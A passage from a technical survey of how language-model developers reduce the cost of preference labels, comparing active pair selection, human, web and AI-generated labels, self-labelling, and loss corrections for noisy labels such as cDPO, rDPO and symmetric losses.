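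The Gemini-based reward model also scored the results, which raises the circularity problem described earlier. Its simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learner assumed, whereas real people's labels do not. The simulator was much larger than the policy, so its preferences were not trivially easy to learn. Still, only an experiment with human annotators can show whether the tenfold saving carries over.

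Outside teams cannot easily check the result. Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce it. The prompts come from an internal collection, and the paper omits the values of ε, the KL weight and the learning rates.

Collecting 20,000 human labels in batches of 64 would also take about 313 rounds, and each round could start only after the previous one finished. If annotators took an hour to return each batch, the labeling would take about 39 eight-hour days. Larger batches would need fewer rounds, but the answers being compared would come from an older policy.

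### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. Nobody has run either experiment. The projection fits this curve to each method's results and extends it:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses disappear. With only 200,000 training prompts, the offline curve has to be extrapolated about 5,000 times beyond the data.

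Small errors in b greatly change the estimated saving at 1 million labels. A 10-fold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at 1 million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million would be about 230-fold, and if it were 2.5, about 3,500-fold. If the two values of b were equal, the saving would stay at 10-fold.

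The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate, but any method trained on a learned reward may level off before reaching it because of over-optimisation or the limits of the model. The tenfold figure was measured in simulation, while the thousandfold figure depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

### Double Thompson sampling

An overlapping DeepMind team had tested several ways of choosing pairs two years earlier, in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). They sampled 100 answers to each prompt from Gemini Nano, a small model, and picked two for a simulated annotator to compare. They trained only a reward model, and measured its quality by having it choose the best of 100 new answers and calculating how often the simulated annotator preferred that answer to an ordinary one.

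They compared four rules:

- Passive sampling takes two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers to which a single reward model gives high scores.
- Infomax takes the pair with the highest variance across an ensemble, which is the rule that Asghari and colleagues later used.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one network from the ensemble at random and takes its favourite answer, then draws again until another network has a different favourite.

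Double Thompson sampling did best, averaged over five seeds. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind. The team attributes this to infomax choosing pairs for their uncertainty alone, even when both answers are clearly bad. Double Thompson sampling chooses answers that could be the best according to at least one network.

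Since passive sampling drew from the same answers, this tenfold saving comes from the choice of pairs. But the language model never changed, and picking the best of 100 answers depends heavily on how well the reward model ranks the top ones. When the policy improves, new samples contain fewer bad answers, which may be why infomax worked well for Asghari and colleagues. They do not report comparing it with double Thompson sampling.

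### Selection by preference variance or difficulty

Other methods choose from an existing dataset. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose prompts instead of pairs. They sample five answers to a prompt, use a reward model to estimate the probability that each answer beats each of the others, and compute the variance of those probabilities. The variance is near zero if all the answers are about equally good and approaches its maximum of 0.25 if nearly every pair has an obvious winner. It measures how much the answers differ in quality according to a single reward model, whereas an ensemble's variance measures how unsure the reward models are.

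The theoretical argument bounds a prompt's DPO gradient by a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, so prompts with very low variance can contribute little to training. The bound does not show that high-variance prompts contribute a lot.

In the experiments, a reward model chose the prompts and also labelled the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on half of each dataset.

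| Model and data | Highest-variance half | Random half | Lowest-variance half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The highest-variance half outperformed the random half every time, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Most of these gaps are within the error of a single comparison, but their consistency makes a small real advantage likely.

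In the paper's main result, the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The paper calls these labels human, although UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. More importantly, the paper doesn't compare the top 10% with a random 10%. The win rate with the full dataset had stopped rising about two-thirds of the way through training, so a random 10% might also have come close.

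Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measure how difficult each pair is for an existing DPO model by subtracting the rejected answer's implicit reward from the preferred answer's. They keep the pairs with the smallest result, which are the most difficult. Across four datasets, training on the 10% of pairs selected this way matched or beat training on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of cases. It also beat five other selection methods.

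This saves training time but no labels, because the calculation depends on which answer the annotator preferred. The smallest gaps are negative, meaning that the DPO model ranks those pairs the opposite way from their labels. These pairs include hard, instructive examples as well as mislabelled ones. The theoretical justification doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that the gaps in good data are not negative. Selecting by preference variance could save labels because it happens before labelling, but it requires a reward model already trained on other preferences.

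### Random selection as a baseline

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether active selection still helps when the answers already come from the current policy. They ran online DPO with small added adapters on four models, using 10,000 examples from each dataset. They compared labelling random pairs with Active Preference Learning (APL), which first picks the prompts where the policy's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

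In each run, the same judge labelled the pairs and scored the trained policy against its SFT model. The judges were DeBERTa, a small, fairly weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, a reward model for safety; and three sizes of GPT-5. The table shows win rates averaged over three seeds, with random selection first and APL second.

| Dataset and judge | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2B |
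|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | 86.3 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 60.5 | 54.9 / 75.9 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 73.7 / 96.5 | 97.9 / 96.7 | 78.9 / 97.4 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | 77.1 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 72.7 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 66.4 | 68.5 / 65.1 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 96.1 / 91.5 | 89.0 / 87.7 | 92.9 / 81.6 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | 92.5 / 72.0 | 62.3 / 64.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 |
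| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 80.7 / 43.9 | 74.3 / 63.1 | 77.3 / 62.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 45.9 / 53.4 | 42.6 / 61.5 | 53.0 / 56.0 |

The fourth model, Qwen2.5 7B, was trained only on UltraFeedback, with GPT-5 judges. Random selection scored higher than APL with all three judges: 53.4% versus 49.1% with GPT-5 nano, 58.1% versus 51.6% with GPT-5 mini, and 54.7% versus 49.0% with the standard GPT-5.

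Random selection had a higher average than APL in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. APL's biggest wins, such as 96.5% against 73.7%, came where random selection's results varied greatly between seeds, which suggests that one of the three runs had failed.

Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. On harmlessness, random selection lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.6 points with Beaver as the judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while APL left it almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that APL may help prevent collapse in fragile settings. The UltraFeedback results do not consistently support this. With Llama as the model and DeBERTa as the judge, accuracy fell 9.4 points under APL but rose 1.1 under random selection. With Skywork as the judge, both methods lowered accuracy by more than 9 points for Qwen3 and Gemma.

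The win rates need some caution. In one example, a Gemma model trained with Beaver was giving only empty answers by step 500, yet its win rate was above 70%. The comparisons with GPT-5 judges, where accuracy hardly changed, are more trustworthy, and they favour random selection.

Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with APL and 9 with random selection, about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify. It would be if an AI model supplied the labels for less than a cent each. But at the GPU prices used earlier, the extra 172 seconds cost 10 to 13 cents, far less than a single human label at $1 or more. With human annotators, the main problem with APL is therefore that it brings no benefit.

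### What could reconcile the findings

The rules differ most clearly in which pairs they select. APL selects pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which are those where the policy already strongly favours one response. If the label matches that preference, DPO gives the pair almost no weight. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so the rule cannot rank pairs. Qi and colleagues select the smallest gaps, and Asghari and colleagues select pairs on which an ensemble disagrees. A failure of APL is therefore weak evidence against either of those rules. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule.

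The baselines also differ. Google DeepMind's tenfold reduction in labels is relative to offline training, and part of it comes from labelling the current policy's answers. Oh and colleagues compare against random selection, which already labels the current policy's answers. It is quite possible that most of the tenfold reduction comes from collecting new answers, and much less from choosing among them.

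A reward model may also make better use of an informative label than DPO does, since it can generalise from that label to unlabelled answers. This would fit with DeepMind's poor results without a reward model, and with the large benefit that Dwaracherla and colleagues found when they trained only a reward model. The size of the pool probably matters too. The best pair out of 100 varied answers can be far more informative than a random pair, but choosing pairs helps less when a well-trained policy writes much the same answer every time.

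None of these experiments used new human labels. Oh and colleagues also compared the methods at a single budget, so their results do not show how many labels either method would need to reach a given quality. Labelling random pairs from the current policy in a few rounds is the safer starting point for a developer. With little extra work, the developer can test a selection rule in the same project by choosing half of each round's pairs at random and half by the rule, training a reward model on each half, and comparing the two models on held-out human labels.

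## Human, web and AI-generated labels

Paid annotators compare pairs of responses using written instructions. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) estimate that expert labels cost $10 to $30 each and take 5 to 10 minutes. Visitors to public chat sites such as Chatbot Arena vote for free, using their own prompts and standards. Web forums supply large numbers of votes, and a developer can treat a highly upvoted reply as preferred to one with few votes. An AI judge can apply a written standard to any number of pairs, usually for less than a cent each.

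### Fourteen datasets, one training method

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared these sources by training their Tülu 2 model with DPO separately on 14 datasets and testing each resulting model on the same 11 benchmarks. In the table, "other skills" is the average of factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Safety | Other skills | Overall average |
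|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | | 91.8 | 49.8 | 56.8 |
| HH-RLHF | paid annotators | 158,530 | 93.1 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | paid annotators | 9,270 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | paid annotators | 9,686 | 90.7 | 49.4 | 56.2 |
| PRM800k | correct over incorrect maths answers | 6,949 | 91.9 | 49.9 | 56.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | chat-site users | 20,465 | 67.3 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
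| Chatbot Arena 2024 | chat-site users | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| StackExchange | forum votes | 500,000 | 92.6 | 50.8 | 57.8 |
| SHP-2 | forum votes | 500,000 | 90.4 | 50.2 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | AI | 19,465 | 89.5 | 50.4 | 56.9 |
| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 91.5 | 50.3 | 57.2 |
| Orca | AI | 12,859 | 90.5 | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 93.1 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | AI | 60,908 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 60.3 |
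| UltraFeedback, averaged aspects | AI | 60,908 | 91.9 | 54.8 | 61.0 |

HelpSteer nearly matched HH-RLHF with 9,270 pairs, a seventeenth as many. This ratio overstates the value of each HelpSteer label, because HH-RLHF was gaining little from additional pairs at its full size. Cutting it to 60,908 pairs lowered the average score by only 0.3 points, to 57.8. If the score kept falling at the same rate with each halving, 9,270 HH-RLHF pairs would give about 57.2, roughly 0.8 points below HelpSteer. HH-RLHF improved truthfulness more, while HelpSteer did better on coding and reasoning.

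Training on the Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score by 24 points in one version and 34 in the other. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The safety score also includes a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, so voters who dislike refusals could have contributed to the drop. On the other skills, training on the 2023 votes gave better results than training on HH-RLHF or HelpSteer. A team with no labelling budget might therefore benefit from combining such votes with safety data from elsewhere, although the study did not try that mixture.

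Training on StackExchange votes also had mixed effects, raising truthfulness from 56.6 to 67.4 but lowering coding from 45.1 to 39.6. The drop in coding is surprising because the site is known for programming answers. Perhaps those answers were too different from what the model would write.

### Why separate scores may help

In HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the judge rated each answer on several aspects. Ivison and colleagues averaged those ratings and treated the answer with the higher average as preferred. UltraFeedback also contains a single overall score for each answer, so it allows the fairest comparison between the two kinds of rating. Using the averaged ratings gave 61.0, and using the overall score gave 60.3.

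One plausible reason is that averaging cancels some of the judge's errors. Suppose each of four ratings has a typical error of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because a judge who likes an answer rates it higher on every aspect, the average has a typical error of 0.79. Separate ratings also make the judge consider accuracy even when one answer reads better. And a developer can leave an aspect out, as the team did with HelpSteer's verbosity rating, so that an answer gets no direct credit for being long.

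The gain of 0.7 points is only slightly larger than the half-point difference that ordinary variation between runs may produce. The good results for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback are consistent with a benefit from separate ratings, but those datasets differ from the rest in other ways.

### What the comparison leaves mixed together

Each dataset has its own prompts, answers, size and judge, so a difference in scores could come from any of them. Ivison and colleagues tested some of these separately by training on subsets of UltraFeedback. With 10,000 pairs each, the average score was 57.3 for answers from the strongest models, 58.1 for those from middling models and 57.5 for those from the weakest, so answer quality mattered little. Prompts seemed to matter somewhat more, since each source of prompts did best on at least one skill, though the overall averages for the larger subsets were within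 about a point of each other.

Most of UltraFeedback's 3-point lead over HelpSteer disappears when the datasets are about the same size. HelpSteer, with 9,270 human-labelled pairs, scored 58.0, while the same UltraFeedback subsets, with about 10,000 AI-labelled pairs each, scored between 57.3 and 58.6. A random 10,000 pairs might do better than these subsets, each of which draws on only one source of prompts or one group of models. Still, the main advantage of the AI labels may be their low price, which made it possible to collect 60,000 of them.

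AlpacaFarm comes closest to a direct comparison of judges because it collected both human and GPT-4 labels. The version trained on GPT-4 labels scored 0.7 points higher but used twice as many pairs, so the result doesn't show which labels are better.

Two other choices may have favoured UltraFeedback. The team picked its DPO settings in trial runs on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then used them for all 14 datasets. GPT-based judges scored several of the benchmarks, and none used people's preferences between answers. Human labels could therefore have captured something people value that the benchmarks didn't measure.

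### Sending only the hard cases to people

Instead of choosing between human and AI labels, a developer can let an AI judge label everything and pay people to correct its likely mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a short description of the task and of what makes an answer good.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and scores both answers in each pair. A large gap in the direction of the label suggests that the label is right. A small or reversed gap suggests that the pair is hard or the label wrong.
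3. The procedure flips the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The procedure leaves out many of the doubtful ones.
5. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

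The experiments used about 9,700 human labels from HH-RLHF (6% of its human labels) and about 6,500 from a set of forum-post summaries (7%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model with its SFT model on 4,000 prompts per task. The table shows the win rates.

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
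| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On these two datasets, GPT-4o's labels alone did about as well as the human labels as collected. On dialogue, the gap is 1.8 points, less than two standard errors (about 2.2), but neither set of labels clearly improved on the SFT model.

The correction in the last row weakens the 6–7% claim. Before the experiments, the team trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped the 25% of dialogue labels and 20% of summary labels that did not match the model's predictions. The corrected labels served as the human annotations in the experiments, so each "human" label that RLTHF used could carry information from the entire dataset. The correction also removed many of the labels that are hard for a reward model to predict,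 and RLTHF depends on a reward model predicting labels correctly. A team that paid annotators for 9,700 new labels would get noisier ones.

RLTHF's lead over random pairs also does not isolate the value of targeting, because RLTHF relabelled everything with a cleaned-up reward model, whereas the random baseline only mixed its human labels into the AI-labelled data. In a separate test on dialogue that started from labels by the smaller GPT-4o mini, the full method reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds. Without the repetition and filtering in step 4, it reached 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels (75.7%). A few thousand corrections seem to have little effect if the reward model also trains on many more uncorrected mistakes.

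Liu and colleagues combine human and AI labels differently in Skywork-Reward-V2. When their reward model gets a human-verified pair wrong, the system retrieves up to eight similar unverified pairs, and several language models label them using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt. The stage involving people produced about 1 million pairs, labelled partly by people and partly by language models. Reward models then filtered millions more pairs automatically, and the final set had 26 million.

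The resulting reward model, based on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven reward-model benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The benchmarks' own labels, rather than a single AI judge, determined which answers were right, but the scores measure only how well the model ranks answers. A small team might also struggle to afford the human labelling, which ran over eight rounds under a strict protocol.

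### Spreading a small seed set

A model trained on a few labels can also label new pairs itself. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) started with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 3.3% of the dataset. The trained model then wrote two answers to each of 8,000 new prompts and labelled the one with the higher implicit reward, measured against the original SFT model, as better. Another round of DPO used these labels, and two more rounds repeated the process with 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. To limit the damage from bad labels, the loss gave the opposite label a weight of 10% on the tenth of pairs where the label looked least certain.

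On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, the length-controlled win rate rose from 9.0% after DPO on the seed pairs to 15.4%. Zephyr-7B-β, which other developers had trained from the same base model with DPO on the full dataset, scored 11.8%.

Much of the gain over Zephyr probably comes from training on new answers, which tends to help whatever the source of the labels. To check whether self-labelling adds anything, Kim and colleagues ran the same kind of repeated training with PairRM, an existing reward model, as the judge. This scored 11.9%, 3.5 points below their self-labelling method. The adjustment for uncertain labels accounts for about one of those points, since the method still scored 14.4% without it.

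The team also varied the size of the seed set, which few studies of preference training do. These are length-controlled win rates after two rounds:

| Share of UltraFeedback labels | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the seed pairs only | 7.9% | 7.7% | 9.0% | 11.4% |
| With self-labelled pairs | 10.4% | 12.4% | 16.2% | 18.5% |

With self-labelling, about 500 labels gave a result between DPO's results with 2,000 and 6,000 labels. The score kept rising as the seed set grew, so self-labelling did not make the original labels redundant. Three random seed sets of 2,000 pairs gave win rates of 16.2%, 13.8% and 16.4%, so the gain over DPO does not depend on an unusually favourable sample.

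The gain from self-labelling depends on the starting model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been through general fine-tuning, self-labelling raised the raw win rate from 25.4% to 34.8%, but the length-controlled win rate only from 24.2% to 25.0%. Most of the raw improvement apparently came from longer answers. A model that labels its own output can reinforce a tendency like this in every round.

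Lee and colleagues use existing SFT data instead of new answers. They score each answer by its average log-probability per token, as SimPO does, and look for the threshold that best separates preferred from rejected answers in the labelled pairs. Each SFT answer counts as good if it scores above the threshold and bad if below. Training begins with the labelled pairs and gradually shifts weight to the SFT answers. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way with 1% of UltraFeedback, about 600 pairs, did better than strong baselines trained on 10%.

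The paper proves that a threshold can separate every preferred answer from every rejected one with high probability, but only if the two groups' average scores are very far apart. With 600 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the gap would have to be about nine standard deviations. In practice, the method instead uses the threshold with the fewest expected errors. This still requires comparing scores across prompts, whereas a preference label only compares two answers to the same prompt. An ordinary answer to an easy question may well score higher than an excellent answer to a hard one.

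Both studies took their small sets of labels from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had supplied them. The results show how much a model can learn from a small number of consistent AI labels. People disagree more, and a model that used 2,000 human labels to label more data would also copy their mistakes into the new labels.

### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Preference pairs can be built without a judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to each prompt from two Qwen 2.5 models and always treated the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. It then used DPO to train Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on these pairs.

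The trained model averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, up from 57.2. The official Tülu 3 model, trained with DPO on answers from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labels, averaged 63.0. Most of the benchmarks have answers that software can check, so this result depends less on an AI judge than the results above. A second test, on the OLMo 2 model, also gave nearly equal scores (55.0 against 54.8).

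With DPO, a model can learn from answers no better than its own. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged only 57.5 on the same benchmarks, but DPO trains on the difference between the answers, which can teach a model something useful even if neither answer is impressive. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with a trivial skill, the number of bold headings in an answer. Their model normally wrote 5.9 headings. It wrote fewer after SFT on answers with three headings, but 81 after DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two.

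In the same experiment, nothing in the pairs indicated when to stop adding headings, and the model eventually made nearly every word a heading. If the stronger model's answers are also a little longer or more confident, DPO may likewise exaggerate those differences along with the useful ones.

Benchmark results improved as the gap in average answer quality between the two models grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model with a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the trained model worse than it was before training. The researchers suspect that training was making the model less likely to produce answers that were much better than it could yet write.

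Model size was a fairly good basis for labelling pairs. The labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, no better than before. But model size can't be used to label preferences specific to one developer. Larger models are generally more competent, but they are not reliably closer to a particular company's tone or a hospital's rules on what to tell patients, so someone still has to label pairs for those preferences.

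### How much SFT data is enough

Example answers also cost money if people write them. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 5–10% of their SFT data, roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations, gave most of the later benefit. They used settings tuned for the full set, so the smaller sets might have done slightly better with their own.

A team with a fixed budget could reasonably stop collecting example answers at about that point and spend the rest on comparisons. However, the evidence comes from one model and one SFT dataset, and the next stage used about 61,000 AI-labelled pairs. The model may have learned from those pairs some of what more example answers would have taught it. With only 2,000 pairs, it might need more SFT data.

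### What AI labels bring with them

Random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a judge's consistent biases remain because they recur in every batch. If GPT-4o favours longer answers, a model trained on a million of its labels will learn that preference more reliably than one trained on a thousand. Self-labelling can make such biases worse, since each round's model becomes the next round's judge. Lee and colleagues warn of this feedback loop, although their own method also uses a partly trained model to label data.

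AI labels also depend on human judgements that somebody else paid for. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba had already used preference data to train the GPT, Llama and Qwen models in these experiments. PairRM learned from existing preference datasets. Liu and colleagues drew on more than 40 public sources, and sent every pair that people had originally labelled to the human-checking stage. "No human labels" therefore means no new human labels. A developer saves on labelling if its users want roughly what earlier annotators wanted, but these experiments give little evidence about how many labels it would need for preferences that no existing model has learned.

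A small sample of human labels can show whether web or AI-generated labels match people's preferences. If people label 400 random pairs and an AI judge agrees on 80%, the standard error is 2 points, and at $1 to $10 per label the check costs $400 to $4,000. Reading the pairs on which they disagree can also reveal biases, such as a stronger preference for long answers. If people choose the longer answer in 55% of the pairs and the judge does so in 70%, more labels from that judge will not correct the bias, and the developer needs a better prompt, a different judge or more human labels.

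## Wrong and disputed labels

A label that another annotator would dispute may reflect a mistake, a close call or a difference in taste. A training loss uses only the label, so it treats all three alike.

### How often labels disagree

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects noise rates from earlier work, where the noise rate is the share of labels that contradict a reference, such as an expert's judgement. The rates ranged from 19% to 37% for crowd workers, from 15% to about 41% for AI judges, and from 21% to 37% for reward models. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates above 25% for HH-RLHF.

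These figures probably overstate how often people make mistakes. Gao and colleagues also simulated annotators by drawing labels at random, with probabilities based on the scores of a large "gold" reward model, and adjusted a temperature to reach each noise rate. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Interpolating between their settings gives a noise rate at that temperature of about 21% on forum-post summaries and 29% on helpful dialogue. If the gold model's scores are on the right scale, pairs of responses with similar scores can produce rates like these on their own.

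The same disagreement rate can have different causes. If each of two annotators independently picks the worse answer 20% of the time, they disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. They would also disagree on 32% if every pair were a close call that splits people 80 to 20, or if a fifth of the population had the opposite taste. Asking the same people again weeks later helps separate these cases. People with a settled taste will repeat their earlier choices, while choices that were slips or close calls will often change.

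### What random flips cost

The simplest model of a mistake is a coin toss that reverses each label with probability e. If the better answer would win with probability p, the labels now favour it with a different probability:

probability with flips − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

If 20% of labels are flipped, an answer preferred 90% of the time appears to be preferred only 74% of the time. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) proves that DPO converges on this distorted probability even with unlimited data. The ranking stays correct as long as the flip rate e is below 50%, because the better answer still wins more often.

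When a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, each label on a nearly even pair is about as random as before but carries only 1 − 2e times the signal, so the same precision takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. Lopsided pairs need an even larger increase, because the flips obscure the few genuine labels that favour the worse answer. The table shows the number of labels needed to measure a reward difference equally precisely, relative to data without flips, assuming the flip rate is known.

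| Random flips | Signal left | Near-even pairs | Pairs with a true difference of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 11 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times | 30 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 134 times |

On near-even pairs, 10,000 labels with 20% of them flipped are worth about 3,600 clean ones. Majority voting is an inefficient way to recover the loss. If three annotators each err 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time and provides 63% as much information as one clean label. Three labels on three different pairs provide 108% as much in total. Repeated labels are still useful for finding out where people disagree.

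Im and Li prove that the number of labels needed grows similarly for a broad family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. In their analysis, that number also depends on the distance between the model's internal representations of the two classes of example. They tested this on short statements about AI behaviour, averaging ten runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy held until a higher flip rate on a behaviour with a separation of 18.3 than on one with a separation of 5.1. A developer can measure this separation before training, but the theory covers only one-token answers and may not apply to long ones.

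Gao and colleagues trained small T5 models with DPO and repeated each run with 5 to 10 seeds. Below 30% noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained models beat the SFT model more than half the time, so a developer who checks only for improvement over SFT could judge noisy labels adequate.

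### Smoothing and debiasing the loss

Two corrections to DPO look almost the same on paper but behave very differently. Write m for the difference in implicit reward between the answer labelled better and the other answer, and L(m) for the usual DPO loss, −log σ(m). Conservative DPO (cDPO) smooths the label:

(1 − e) × L(m) + e × L(−m)

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the flipped term and rescales:

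[ (1 − e) × L(m) − e × L(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

With e at 0.2, the cDPO loss on a single pair is lowest when σ(m) is 0.8, or m is about 1.4. Beyond that point the loss pushes m back down, so no single label can push the two answers far apart. Smoothing repeats the distortion from flipped labels instead of undoing it. If 20% of labels are flipped, a true 90% preference becomes 74% in the labels, and smoothing lowers the target again to 64%.

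The rDPO loss does undo the distortion on average. A pair keeps its correct label with probability 1 − e and gets the wrong one with probability e. When the loss is averaged over both cases, the L(−m) terms cancel, leaving L(m), the loss with no flipped labels.

This correction has a drawback when each pair has only one label. The rDPO loss on that pair keeps falling as m grows, and with e at 0.2 the gradient weight never drops below one third, whereas DPO's approaches zero. The value of e also has to be close to the true flip rate. If the labels contain no flips but the developer sets e to 0.2, the target for a 90% preference becomes (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6 = 117%. No policy can reach that, so training keeps increasing m indefinitely. To estimate the flip rate, the developer could have an expert relabel clear-cut pairs. With 200 pairs and a 20% flip rate, the standard error would be about 3 percentage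 points.

Papers name these two losses inconsistently. Some call the smoothed loss rDPO, and Liang and colleagues describe both as label smoothing. The losses differ in the sign in front of e × L(−m), which is plus in the smoothed loss and minus in the debiased one.

### Discounting labels that the policy contradicts

Several methods reduce the extra weight that DPO gives to pairs whose labels the policy contradicts, without needing to know e.

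Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues explain why this can work in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025). They call a loss ℓ symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is always the same constant. The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), qualifies because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1. With random flips, the average loss on a pair becomes:

(1 − e) × ℓ(m) + e × ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2e) × ℓ(m) + e × constant

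Flipped labels scale this loss down and add a constant to it, so its minimum stays in the same place. They can move the minimum of the DPO loss, because L(m) + L(−m) grows as m moves away from zero.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, reach nearly the same place by another route. Their Dr. DPO replaces the average loss with:

−β′ × log( average over pairs of e^(−L(m)/β′) )

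Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not the flip rate. The formula gives more weight to pairs whose labels are already likely under the policy, and a smaller β′ strengthens this effect. At the default β′ of 1, the formula simplifies to −log(average of σ(m)). Minimising this also minimises the average of σ(−m), so over a whole dataset, default Dr. DPO has the same minimum as the sigmoid loss.

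ROPO also uses the sigmoid loss, but adds a DPO term. In the main experiments of Liang and colleagues, the sigmoid term has 14 times the weight of the DPO term. The table compares the methods' gradient weights, scaled so that a pair with m = 0 has a weight of 1 under each method. For cDPO and rDPO, e = 0.2.

| Method | m = −3 | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
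| cDPO | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1 | 0.23 | −0.51 |
| rDPO | 1.54 | 1.28 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Sigmoid loss, Dr. DPO | 0.18 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| ROPO | 0.40 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

Every m is zero at the start of training. If the policy later strongly contradicts a label (m = −3), DPO nearly doubles that label's weight, while the sigmoid loss cuts it by more than four fifths. The sigmoid loss's discount therefore reflects what the policy has learned from the other labels.

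ROPO also edits the data. It alternates between training and dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest loss. For each dropped pair, it samples new answers from the policy, pairs them with the original answers, and labels the original answer as better. It then adds the new pair with the smallest loss, so that the prompt stays in the dataset.

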